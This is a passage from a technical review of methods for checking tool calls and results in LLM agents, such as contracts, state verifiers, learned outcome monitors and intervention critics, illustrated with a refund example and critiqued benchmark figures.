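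where the sum runs over all the candidates u. If three tools have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first fails its precondition, the other two get probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. (The published algorithm is simpler and tries the surviving tools one after another.)

Liu and colleagues sketch a proof that, if the contracts are sound, the state changes only through results that passed their postconditions. This guarantee is narrow because "trusted" means only that an entry has passed a check, and a false value can pass a check that doesn't test for its error.

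In one ToolGate example, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first tool returns 72 degrees and sunny, which would answer the question. But the tool's postcondition also requires a humidity reading, so ToolGate discards the result and calls a second weather service. A contract that requires more than the task needs can therefore cause an extra call, and the run would have failed without a second service.

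### The refund under ToolGate

Suppose someone has written these contracts for the three refund tools:

| Tool | What the state must contain | What the result must contain |
|---|---|---|
| `find_order` | A customer | Exactly one order number |
| `quote_refund` | An order number | A whole number of cents, a sixteen-digit quote number and an expiry time |
| `issue_refund` | A quote number whose expiry time is still ahead | A confirmation with the same quote number and amount |

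In a normal run, only `find_order` is available at first. Its order number enters the state and makes `quote_refund` available, whose result in turn makes `issue_refund` available. The six breaks from the worked example fare very differently:

| Break | What happens under ToolGate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | The state has 4250 cents, so the precondition holds. The agent writes 4250 in the euro field, and the postcondition finds the mismatch after the payment | Noticed too late |
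| Invented number | The state has no quote, so `issue_refund` is unavailable | Prevented |
| Expired quote | The precondition compares the expiry time with the clock and fails | Prevented |
| Outdated amount | The quote has the right form and enters the state as trusted | Missed |
| Altered text | The masked number no longer has sixteen digits, so ToolGate rejects the quote, provided it checks after the filter has run | Prevented, but the customer gets no refund |
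| Repeated refund | The harness resends the payment below the level at which ToolGate works | Missed |

The wrong unit gets through because ToolGate's published algorithm tests the precondition before the model has written any arguments, so the precondition can cover only the state. The paper's statistics suggest that the software does more, since they count calls with invented argument values among those rejected before execution. Comparing the amount in the finished call with the amount in the state, after converting both to the same unit, would prevent the €4,250 payment.

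Discarding a result also doesn't undo what the tool did. Suppose `issue_refund` pays the customer but returns a confirmation without the amount. ToolGate discards the confirmation, records no refund and moves on to the next candidate. If that candidate issues store credit, the customer receives both the refund and the credit. This design suits tools that only look things up. A tool with external effects also needs one of the protections from the previous section, such as an idempotency key or a way to look up the outcome.

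Failed tools also stay on the list for the rest of the task. A single garbled reply from `quote_refund` would therefore rule out a retry, even though retrying is the obvious remedy for a temporary fault.

### How much does ToolGate help?

Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate with Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on two benchmarks, ToolBench and MCP-Universe. ToolBench has three groups of tasks built on more than 16,000 web interfaces, and MCP-Universe uses live MCP servers. They compared ToolGate with five existing methods. The strongest of these was ToolChain*, which searches for a good sequence of calls but doesn't check contracts.

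On ToolBench, ToolGate completed more tasks than ToolChain* in all twelve comparisons, by 2.5 to 4.3 percentage points. On MCP-Universe, each gain represents very few tasks, although the gains look larger in percentages. The table gives the numbers of tasks solved, calculated from the published rates, with ToolChain* first and ToolGate second.

| Model | Location navigation (45 tasks) | Repository management (33) | Financial analysis (40) | Extra tasks solved |
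|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 7.5 → 8.5 | 6 → 7 | 22 → 24 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.5 → 10 | 7 → 8 | 25 → 27 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5 → 16 | 13 → 15 | 34 → 36 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5 → 15 | 12 → 14 | 32 → 35 | 7.5 |

The scores may include half tasks because they average two runs. A difference of one or two tasks in any single cell could easily be chance. The consistent direction of the differences is more persuasive, but the four models attempted the same tasks, so their results aren't independent.

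On ToolBench, a language model also judged whether each solution was better than a fixed reference solution, and ToolGate did not always score highest on this measure. In the third task group, ToolChain* beat the reference more often than ToolGate did with DeepSeek V3.2 (88.8% against 81.3%) and slightly more often with Qwen3-235B (83.5% against 82.3%). LATS, another search method, also scored higher than ToolGate with both models. For GPT-5.2, the paper's text reports that ToolGate led ToolChain* by about 4 to 6% on this measure, but the results table shows leads of 2.2 to 3.5 points.

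The researchers also switched off parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. These are the average success rates across the three MCP-Universe domains:

| Version | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ToolGate | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| No precondition check | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| No postcondition check | 30.9% | 46.2% |
| Neither check | 27.2% | 37.6% |
| ToolChain*, for comparison | 34.2% | 51.5% |

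Checking a tool's results evidently matters more than checking the state before the call. Without its precondition check, ToolGate does about as well as ToolChain*, but without its postcondition check it does clearly worse. The exact size of these drops is uncertain. For example, one of the weakened versions scored 79.6% on the 40 financial tasks, which no single run of 40 tasks can produce.

On MCP-Universe, the checks rejected 29.4% of all tool calls, 17.6% before execution and 11.8% after. Before execution, the most common reason was an invented value (8.4% of calls), followed by a format error (5.1%) and a missing earlier step (4.1%). After execution, the most common reason was an empty result (6.3%). Liu and colleagues treat empty results as silent failures, and many surely are, but an empty result can be correct, for example when a customer has no orders. They don't report how many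 of the rejections were mistaken.

The paper's conclusion is also inconsistent with the rest of the paper. It describes ToolGate as a method of evaluating models and reports that current models rely on tools too much, which none of the experiments measured. The experimental results fit what one would expect from checking tool outputs, but they need independent replication.

### Who writes the contracts?

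Liu and colleagues don't say who wrote ToolGate's contracts, only that they extracted descriptions of each tool's function from its documentation. Writing contracts by hand for 16,000 interfaces would be an enormous job, so a model or program probably produced most of them.

Babu and Iyer's Contract2Tool uses a language model to infer what a tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. The model's evidence can include the tool's name, description, schema, documentation and traces, which are records of the task's state before and after a call. A program then translates the model's wording into a fixed vocabulary, so that "event identifier" always becomes the same variable, and rejects anything it can't translate.

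The evaluation compared the results with hand-made contracts for 100 invented tools. The table gives averages over several models. F1 combines the share of the true variables that a model found with the share of its answers that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

| Evidence | F1 for what the tool requires | F1 for what it produces | Correct risk label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 63% |
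| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 67% |
| The above and schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 67% |
| The above and documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 67% |

With schemas and documentation, the models could identify almost perfectly what a tool needs, but they became slightly worse at working out what it produces. For a calendar search, several models recorded the product as a list of events instead of the one event identifier that the next tool needs. A trace shows that the call produces the identifier, which is absent before the call and present after it. With both documentation and traces, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 for requirements and 0.98 for products.

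Such small differences matter because the contracts determine which tools the agent sees. Babu and Iyer use them in a filter that offers only tools whose requirements are met and which lead towards the goal. They followed the correct solutions through 283 steps and checked whether the filter offered the right next tool. With contracts that Opus 4.8 derived from documentation, the filter offered the right tool in 84.1% of steps and no tool in 7.8%. With traces, it offered the right tool at every step.

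Finally, four models carried out 102 tasks each with different ways of choosing which tools to show:

| Tools shown | Success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 77.5% | 26,172 |
| Five best keyword matches | 62.0% | 4,482 |
| Filter with hand-made contracts | 99.0% | 2,532 |
| Filter with inferred contracts | 98.0% | 2,528 |

The gap between 0.980 and 0.990 is about four of the 408 runs, all with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each of the other three models did equally well with both sets of contracts. The averages exclude a fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, which failed nearly every task even with the hand-made contracts, apparently because it couldn't produce compatible tool calls.

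This is a very favourable setting for inferred contracts. The tools were simulated, and the traces came mostly from correct solutions to the benchmark's own tasks, so they contained only the state changes that the test required. The filter also showed the models exactly one tool at each step, so they had little to decide. Real logs would be less complete and might never include a tool's rarer effects.

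An inferred contract of this kind also contains fairly little detail. It could record that `issue_refund` requires a quote number and that `quote_refund` produces one, which rules out paying before getting a quote, but it would not include the currency or the expiry time. The risk labels were wrong about a third of the time, and Babu and Iyer recommend that people review the contracts of high-risk tools.

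Hiding a tool makes a condition capability-bound only if the harness also rejects calls to hidden tools. Weng and colleagues found that some harnesses don't. Goose, a general-purpose agent, accepted the names of tools it had not offered. Another system, JARVIS, gave its model an empty list to choose from, and the model picked a tool from outside the list in all five runs.

### Checking a call against the machine

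A verifier for a coding agent can often work without written contracts, because it can infer a call's preconditions from the call. For example, the command `python reproduce.py` requires `reproduce.py` to be in the current folder. The verifier can check for the file without knowing which earlier call, if any, should have created it.

Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, first measured how often coding agents assume something false. They took 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, from a public collection and searched them for errors. Two of them inspected the candidates by hand, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed that 9,595 calls, 7.9% of the total, relied on a false assumption. Such calls occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones.

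| False assumption about | Share of the 9,595 calls |
|---|---|
| Files, folders or the current folder | 43.3% |
| Python packages and the names they contain | 41.9% |
| The tool's own arguments, or the state of the editor | 14.7% |
| Software versions | 0.04% |

When an agent did recover, it typically took three steps and 22,400 tokens to repeat the command correctly. In 30.3% of the traceable cases, it never repeated the command. These mistakes may not have caused the failed runs, since an agent that is already failing probably makes more of them.

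Shan and colleagues write the idea behind their verifier, StateMirror, as

H(a, s) = {p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false}.

Here a is the proposed call, s is the state of the machine, φ(a) is the set of assumptions the call makes, and ψ(p, s) tests whether assumption p is true in state s. H is therefore the set of false assumptions, and StateMirror raises a warning if H is not empty.

To find φ(a), StateMirror parses the command and any Python script it would run. For `from dvc import DVC`, it extracts the assumptions that a package named `dvc` exists and that the package contains `DVC`. It then checks these assumptions against the files without running the command. Here the package exists but has no `DVC`, so the import would fail. The assumptions also depend on the operation, since reading a file requires the file to exist, but creating one usually requires only the folder. If StateMirror can't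 decide whether an assumption is true, it lets the call through.

The researchers tested it on 2,508 calls from four coding agents, of which human annotators had marked 1,401 as relying on a false assumption.

| | StateMirror warned | StateMirror stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| False assumption | 1,011 | 390 |
| No false assumption | 64 | 1,043 |

The program was right in 94.0% of its warnings (precision) and found 72.2% of the bad calls (recall). Most of the 390 misses occurred because it failed to extract the assumption or reconstruct the relevant script, rather than because it tested an assumption wrongly.

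The 94% precision depends on the mix of calls in the test, more than half of which were bad. If only 80 calls in 1,000 were bad, as in the SWE-agent runs, the same error rates would produce about 58 correct warnings and 53 false ones. However, the harmless calls in the test were unusually hard to classify because the researchers had chosen ones that looked like failures. In a live trial on 385 tasks, StateMirror raised 50 warnings in 3,829 calls, and 46 of the flagged calls failed when they ran. Its precision in ordinary use therefore seems close to the published figure.

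On successful runs, StateMirror found only 53.2% of the bad calls. Many of the calls it missed depended on temporary files or on values that exist only while a program is running, which can't be inspected beforehand. Its 98.9% precision on these runs means little, because 823 of the 866 calls were bad, so flagging every call would have given a precision of 95%.

Three language models did the same job less well than StateMirror. The best of them, Qwen3.7 Plus, had a precision of 69.4% and a recall of 53.5%. The models took a median of 14 to 18 seconds per call, while StateMirror took 1.5 milliseconds. But the models had only a condensed description of the project and couldn't open its files. The comparison is good evidence for checking the machine's actual state instead of guessing it, but a model that could run the same lookups might do much better.

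To find out whether the warnings help an agent, Shan and colleagues took 79 runs in which StateMirror had flagged a call. They replayed each run up to that point, blocked the call and let the agent continue with the warning. The average time fell from 739 to 623 seconds, and the number of tokens fell by 11.8%. The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks either way, because it would have got much the same information from an ordinary error message a moment later. The benefit could be greater for calls that wouldn't produce an error, such as a payment with a wrong amount, but StateMirror doesn't cover those.

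### Finding a broken hand-over before the run

If a developer lays out a task's steps in advance, a verifier can check them against each other before the agent starts. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A language model reads the instructions for each step and writes down what the step needs and what it should produce. Lean then checks whether earlier steps supply everything each step needs.

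One of their examples is a workflow for answering questions about a research paper. Two of its steps don't fit together:

| | `find_evidence` produces | `compose_answer` reads |
|---|---|---|
| List of extracts | `snippets` | `passages` |
| In each extract | `text` and `source` | `quote` and `page` |
| Overview | Nothing | `summary` |

Each instruction is reasonable alone, and both steps refer to the same variable, `evidence_pack`. If the workflow ran, `compose_answer` would find no passages, page numbers or summary, and a model might well make them up. Lean reports the error before the run, identifying the step and listing the missing fields.

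Comparing schemas could also catch this case, if the steps had schemas. Lean4Agent can also detect information loss that doesn't involve a variable. In one workflow for fixing software bugs, each step started with an empty conversation, so the last steps, which had to test and submit "your fix", had no record of what the fix was. Once every step could see the conversation so far, GPT-5.2's success rate on 50 hard problems rose from 52% to 62%, and GLM-5's from 48% to 60%.

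They also compared workflows that passed the check with ones that failed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 40 candidates, and the researchers picked three of each kind for each of two benchmarks. Averaged over five models, the passing workflows solved 58.3% of the hard software problems and the failing ones solved 43.5%. On questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. With only three workflows in each group, an unusually poor one could explain much of the difference. The repaired workflow is better evidence because only one thing about it changed.

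A workflow can fail a check even when no data is missing. Of the 40 workflows for questions about papers, 21 failed, but only 8 still failed without the rules that apply to a workflow as a whole. Some of those rules reflect views about good design, such as the view that a model should judge the options in a multiple-choice question either all together or independently, so that one verdict doesn't influence the next. These views may be sensible, but a workflow that ignores them can still run.

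The researchers checked 1,460 of the model-written conditions by hand and found 36 that were wrong, mostly because they were too lenient. Correcting them didn't change any workflow's verdict.

The proof also assumes that each step will produce its specified output whenever it receives its required inputs. Lean can therefore show that `quote_refund` is due to supply an amount before `issue_refund` reads one. It can't show that the amount will be right, and the order from which `quote_refund` calculates it may not exist when the check runs. Lean4Agent has a separate stage that searches the record of a finished run for the step that violated its contract, but this happens after the refund has been issued.

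## What should the agent be told after a bad result?

Some faults appear only when a tool returns its result, so a check before the run can't catch them. A verifier that finds one during the run can discard the result, as ToolGate does, or pass it to the agent with a warning. In *Outcome Monitors* (August 2026), Panthi and Abdelfattah tested warnings that let the agent decide what to do next.

Agents handle failures much better when they come with an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults in the tools of six models. The agents responded as though something was wrong in 91.3% of trials after an error message, but in only 58.8% after a well-formed wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a fault, so the 58.8% probably overstates how often they noticed the fault. A prompt asking for a check after every call did not close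 the gap.

### Learning rules from clean runs

Panthi and Abdelfattah's program reads records of runs where nothing went wrong. It keeps a pattern as a rule if every record fits it and there are enough examples.

| Rule | Minimum evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Echoed field | 2 calls with results | The flight number in the result matches the one in the call |
| Positive number | 3 results | A price is above zero |
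| Allowed category | 4 results, with at most 8 different values | The currency is one that the tool has returned before |
| Linear relation | 4 results, with at least 3 different values | One field is always 1.8 times another, plus 32 |
| Date order | 2 results | The start date is not after the end date |

The program also learns which fields a tool returns and what types they have.

Suppose a weather tool returns the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and four clean runs contain the pairs (10, 50), (15, 59), (20, 68) and (20, 68). The program learns the rule

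Fahrenheit = 1.8 × Celsius + 32.

If the tool later returns 25 °C and 68 °F, the result breaks the rule, which gives 77 °F for 25 °C. But if the tool returns yesterday's 20 °C and 68 °F, the outdated reading passes because the two values match. In the refund example, an echo rule could catch a quote for the wrong order if `quote_refund` repeats the order number. None of these rules would catch a quote that is €10 too high.

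The program learned 15,041 rules from 400 clean runs in under two seconds, without calling a model. Some of the rules probably reflect coincidences in those runs. For example, one rule that later raised a warning tied a cart's subtotal to the number of items in it. In most shops, that rule would hold only if every item cost the same.

### What the warning contains

When a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the result intact and attaches a warning. The warning names the broken rule and lists tools that the agent could use to recover. The list always includes the tool that returned the bad result, plus any of the agent's other tools that the benchmark's public files name as substitutes.

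In one real case, a weather tool returned text in its `celsius_now` field, which the rule required to be an integer. The warning gave the field, the expected type and the observed type, and listed that tool and one other weather tool. The agent could call either tool, do something else or ignore the warning.

### The ToolMaze trial

Panthi and Abdelfattah chose 80 tasks from the two hardest workflow types in Zhu and colleagues' ToolMaze benchmark. In each task, one tool returned a wrong result without an error, either once or on every call. Each model attempted every task with and without warnings. Even without warnings, the prompt included an instruction to check whether results made sense.

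| Model | Completed without warnings (of 80) | Completed with warnings (of 80) | Tasks gained | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14 | 27 | 15 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 23 | 14 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 3 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 5 | 25 | 21 | 1 |
| All four (of 320) | 35 | 90 | 62 | 7 |
| MiniMax M3 (separate replication) | 5 | 20 | 17 | 2 |

This is strong evidence that the warnings help on these tasks. All five models improved, and the researchers had fixed the tasks and the analysis in advance. Reasoning was off in these runs, but the two DeepSeek models improved by a similar amount with reasoning on, from 27 to 55 of 160. Even with warnings, the four main models failed 230 of 320 runs.

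Across 484 warnings, agents switched to a listed substitute 48.6% of the time, called some other tool 33.5% of the time, retried the same tool 14.0% of the time and made no further calls 3.9% of the time.

ToolMaze is a favourable setting for this kind of advice because it corrupts only one tool in each group of substitutes, so a listed substitute normally works. Panthi and Abdelfattah point out that 91.5% of warnings left at least two recovery options, but one of those options is the tool that has just failed, so a list of two contains only one alternative. In practice, the substitute might fail too, for example if two weather tools draw on the same faulty source.

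### Retail and everyday apps

The second trial used the retail part of Tau-bench, in which an agent serves customers of a simulated shop. Panthi and Abdelfattah planted two faults in each of 50 tasks, one at a time. One fault gave an order a status that the shop doesn't use, and the other made the payment differ from the total price of the items.

Warnings raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's completions from 6 to 20 of 50 when the fault was an impossible status, and no task got worse. Completions stayed at 35 of 50 when the fault was a wrong payment, because the model completed nine more tasks with warnings but failed nine others that it had completed without them. V4 Pro's completion rate rose by 18 percentage points on the status fault and 6 on the payment fault, though the 6-point gain could easily be due to chance.

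In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the warnings had no net effect. V4 Flash completed 25 of 32 faulty tasks both with and without them, although the monitor raised a warning in every faulty task. In a smaller development sample, warnings had seemed to help when a field had the wrong type, and completions rose from 12 to 15 of 18. In the later sample, completions of tasks of this kind fell from 13 to 11 of 16 with warnings.

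Panthi and Abdelfattah conclude that warnings help most when the fault would otherwise stop the agent from completing the task. This is plausible, but they noticed the pattern after seeing the results, and part of it arises because warnings can't help much when the agent rarely fails. In AppWorld, the agent failed only seven tasks without warnings.

### Which part of the warning helps?

To find out what produced the gain, the researchers varied the warning on two sets of 57 ToolMaze tasks. The table combines the results for both DeepSeek models.

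| Comparison | Completed (of 114) |
|---|---|
| Warning names the broken rule | 40 |
| Warning only says that the result may be unreliable | 43 |
| | |
| General warning arrives with the bad result | 33 |
| General warning arrives with the next good result | 32 |
| | |
| General warning on every result, with the list of tools | 43 |
| General warning on every result, without the list | 30 |
| No warning | 29 |

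They conclude that the list of recovery tools causes the gain, and that neither diagnostic detail nor timing makes a detectable difference. But the experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more, and the gain in the main trial was 17 points. The 95% interval for the effect of diagnostic detail runs from 11 points worse to 6 points better, so naming the broken rule could still be moderately useful.

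The experiment that removed the list also supports only a narrow conclusion, because the same warning accompanied every result, good or bad. Without the list, the warning gave the agent no clue about which result to doubt, so its failure to help is unsurprising. On ToolMaze, the researchers didn't test a warning that appeared only on suspect results and listed no tools.

In Tau-bench and AppWorld, the warnings described the broken rule but listed no recovery tools. V4 Flash's completions with the impossible status still more than tripled in Tau-bench, so a warning can help without a list. In AppWorld, the warnings had no net effect. On ToolMaze, a simpler detector that used only the tools' schemas raised V4 Flash's completions from 13 to 21 of 80, compared with 25 for the learned rules. Only 12% of the simpler detector's warnings listed more than one recovery option. The gain of eight tasks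 could be chance (p = 0.057), but it is some evidence that the benefit doesn't come entirely from the list.

The list may also help because it shows which tools are interchangeable. None of ToolMaze's 270 tool descriptions name a substitute. Naming substitutes in the descriptions might provide some of the benefit without a monitor, but nobody has tested this.

### Advice the agent can act on

Other experiments also favour feedback that names something the agent can do. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two small models plan moves in 50 text games. With only an error message, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B won 14 games. It won 18 when the feedback identified the failed command, and 36 when the feedback also listed the permitted commands. Llama-3.1-8B won 8, 9 and 29 games with the same three types of feedback.

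*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) gave agents that had failed a task either a description of the problem with their tools or ten extra rounds without a hint. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 84.0% accuracy with the description and 52.0% with the extra rounds. In ContractBench, however, giving agents only a failure label worked barely better than a plain retry.

Newer models can follow advice too literally. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. The models could act only through the tools provided.

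| Failure | Message to the agent | Tasks recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Expired login | The cause only | 82% |
| Expired login | The cause and a terminal command that the agent can't run | 45% |
| Expired login | The cause and the name of the login tool | 84% |
| Rate limit | "Operation failed." | 59% |
| Rate limit | The cause only | 5% |
| Rate limit | The cause and "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| Rate limit | The cause and an instruction to wait, then repeat a named call | 88% |

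The terminal command cut GPT-6 Astra's recovery from 75% to 6%, even though the agent had a login tool that would have worked. The rate-limit results partly reflect the test's design, because the limit cleared at once and an agent that stopped failed the task. In practice, stopping might have been sensible. When the fault was in the agent's own call, such as a wrong unit, the wording changed average recovery by at most four percentage points.

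Error messages often give unsuitable advice. Xu and Wu surveyed 3,001 error messages from 150 popular Model Context Protocol servers. Of the 949 that suggested a next step, half gave advice that depended on something the server couldn't know about the caller, such as whether it had a terminal. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, examined 21 failures from ten servers. The protocol's standard machine-readable fields showed that something had failed in 18 cases. They didn't identify the specific cause or what to repair in any of the 21.

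Advice can also make an agent give up too soon. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared advice, in the form of a list of unfinished steps and instructions, with a neutral message offering another turn. GPT-4o mini completed 124 of 216 tasks with the advice and 142 with the neutral message. In all 20 tasks that it completed only with the neutral message, the advice led it to stop after a rate limit. This may be because the advice ended by telling the agent to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked. In a separate study, the advice made GPT-6.1 Sol fail 17 of 215 tasks that it otherwise completed, and didn't help it complete any others.

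Gupta later revised the advice and added information about which actions had taken effect. GPT-4o mini then left 82 of 96 tasks in the correct final state, compared to 72 with the neutral message. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 already solved every recoverable case for which a result was available, so the advice could not improve their results on those cases.

The position of the message also matters. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) gave 13 open models the same advice at different places in the conversation. With the original error message and no advice, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after an unfixable error in 95% of cases. When the advice replaced the failed call, the model stopped in only 2% of cases. When the failed call stayed in the conversation and the advice followed as a new user message, the model stopped every time.

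In ToolMaze, the second arrangement raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It had no measurable effect on Kraishan's benchmark. Woo and colleagues would advise the agent to retry only calls that are safe to repeat.

### Cost and false warnings

A second model could review the agent's work instead. In *Reinforced Agent*, Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) have a reviewer check each tool call before it runs. Panthi and Abdelfattah built a version with the DeepSeek models and compared it with their warnings on 80 other ToolMaze tasks.

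| Method | Completed (of 160) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 29 | $1.85 |
| Warnings | 53 | $1.98 |
| Reviewing model | 35 | $11.09 |

The warnings added $0.13 to the cost and the reviewer added $9.24. The cost difference is convincing, but the task comparison is unfair to the reviewer, because it checks calls and these faults were in the results. The original reviewer also worked with GPT-4o and might perform differently.

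False warnings can cause harm even though the agent is free to ignore them. On 114 runs without a fault, the monitor raised 16 false warnings. The number of completed tasks stayed at 74, but five tasks succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it. Some of these changes may be random, since V4 Flash completed 12 of 57 faulty tasks without warnings in one experiment and 17 of the same 57 in another.

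The best estimate is therefore that the monitor does no net harm on clean runs, but the data are compatible with a loss of about 5 points. If the true loss were that large and the benefit on faulty tasks were about 11 points, the low end of its interval, the warnings would improve results overall only if at least 32% of tasks had a fault, which is likely to be true of few working systems.

### Faults from real incidents

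The learned rules detected 79.6% of wrong results on the faults built into ToolMaze and falsely flagged 1.39% of correct ones. Panthi and Abdelfattah then tested the rules on eight new fault types based on incidents Wu documented. Whoever designed these faults had not seen the rules. Detection fell to 46.1% with V4 Flash and 45.3% with V4 Pro.

With V4 Flash, the monitor caught 83% of faults that changed structured values, but only 22% of corruption inside plausible text. It flagged 3 of 10 error pages returned in place of real content and none of the 8 truncated results. It could well have missed the cached error page that led to Wu's "platform crisis" report.

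The warnings did not change the number of completed tasks in this test, since agents already completed about two-thirds despite the faults. But a run could count as a success even when a corrupted value had spread. The researchers could trace the corrupted value in 122 runs without warnings. It reached a later call or the final answer in at least 27 of them, and 17 of those still counted as successes on the benchmark.

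Wu found a similar limit in the assistant's own automated checks. In a review of 15 incidents, the existing checks had prevented none, while checks written afterwards blocked 87% from recurring.

Panthi and Abdelfattah ran the detector on recorded responses from 427 public tools. It flagged 0.80% of the responses, mostly for missing or unexpected fields. Some flagged responses were marked as successful but contained real errors, such as "invalid ident" from a flight service. The rules about positive numbers, categories, echoed fields and linear relations accounted for only 26 of 590 violations. The test involved no agent, so it provides no evidence about recovery.

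### Does the format matter?

Sigdel and Baral changed only the form of the information about each tool. One version described the tools in prose, and another used JSON Schema. A third combined the schemas with structured error messages that identified the field at fault. The agent had a limited number of steps to diagnose or fix a software problem.

Their pilot used one very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, on eight tasks. It produced 276 scored runs, and not one succeeded.

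| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and structured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the tool's input rules | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that did not advance the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The pilot suggests that schemas can reduce malformed calls, which fell by 31%. But the total for the three kinds of wasted call fell only from 6.86 per run with prose to 6.75 with schemas, because useless calls mostly replaced the malformed ones.

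The pilot can't show whether structured errors help an agent recover, because no run recovered under any condition. The averages for the two schema versions are identical, so this model apparently didn't use the extra information, though a more capable model might. Sigdel and Baral also planned to compare a generic error message with two increasingly detailed ones, which would have tested the effect of diagnostic detail directly, but they report no results for that comparison.

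Ray and Goyal's text games are better evidence about feedback format because their models could win. Given the same repair information, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B won 35 games with prose feedback and 36 with JSON. Llama-3.1-8B won 29 with each format.

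## Can a verifier safely correct a call?

A verifier that flags a call can replace it, or block it until the agent changes it. The replacement may also be wrong, and if the original call was right, the verifier has made a task fail that would have succeeded. Suppose the refund agent correctly converts 4250 cents and asks `issue_refund` for €42.50. A verifier that mistakes this figure for cents and converts it again would send the customer less than 50 cents.

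INTACT, from Yang and colleagues, largely avoids this risk because it changes only the form in which a call is sent. In *Outcome Monitors*, the agent receives warnings but chooses the next call itself.

### When a correction costs more than it saves

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (*The Intervention Paradox*, 2026) trained a small model, the critic, to predict from an agent's steps whether a run would fail. Given one step from a failed run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the failed run's step as riskier about 94% of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

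On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the success rate of MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to 38% with the undo and to 35% with the warning. GLM-4.7 started at 70% and lost at most four points. The harm an accurate critic does can therefore depend heavily on the agent.

Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

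p · r − (1 − p) · d,

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d). For an agent that fails 10% of its tasks, a verifier that rescues half of the failures still does net harm if it ruins more than about 5.6% of the successes.

The condition favours intervention when agents usually fail. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time. Vasudev and colleagues estimated r at 12% and d at 56%, which puts the break-even failure rate at 82%. As predicted, intervention helped by up to 2.8 percentage points in the full test. The estimate of d is rough, though, because an agent that fails so often has few successes that intervention could disrupt.

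Even a critic that intervened only in runs that would otherwise have failed would have raised the success rate on HotPotQA by just 4 to 8 percentage points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points. Running a task twice is fine for answering questions but not for making payments, because the second run could pay again.

Blocking a call without replacing it can also leave the task unfinished and increase token use. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had a verifier reject calls that broke the rules of Tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark. After a block, GPT-OSS-20B completed the task in at most 21% of runs, and almost never in the harder retail tasks. The agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Runs with a blocked call were probably harder to begin with, and both models tested were small.

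Coding agents did much better with the warnings from Shan and colleagues, correcting 95% of the flagged calls. Those warnings name a specific missing file or package, which usually suggests the remedy.

### TwinCheck

Dai and Huang (2026), in *TwinCheck*, let a verifier replace a call only if the record of the task contains specific evidence of a mistake. One of three conditions must hold:

- **Unrequested reversal.** The agent is about to undo a step that has just succeeded, and the user's latest message doesn't ask for this.
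- **Repeat after an error.** The agent is about to make exactly the same call that has just failed.
- **Outdated value.** The call uses a value from earlier in the conversation, but the user's latest message contains exactly one value of that type, and it is different.

TwinCheck then builds an alternative, the "negative twin". For a reversal, it deletes the offending call. If no calls remain and the earlier steps succeeded, it tells the user that the operation is complete. For an outdated value, it substitutes the new value and changes nothing else. In other cases, a model writes the alternative, and most new values in it must already appear in the record since the user's latest message.

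The twin must fit the tool's schema. It must also have the same number of calls as the original and resemble it closely, unless the evidence justifies a larger change. A language model then compares the two calls in both orders, because such judges can favour the option they see first. In both orders it must prefer the twin, find a fatal error only in the original, report a confidence of at least 0.98 and score the twin at least 0.5 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. If any of these conditions is not met, the original call runs. TwinCheck replaces at most one action per task.

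The model's comparison matters because the evidence can be misleading. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on order 5512 and then adds, "You handled 5498 very well last time." The agent correctly requests a quote for 5512, but the latest message contains one different order number, so TwinCheck could build a twin that refunds 5498, and only the model's comparison could prevent that refund.

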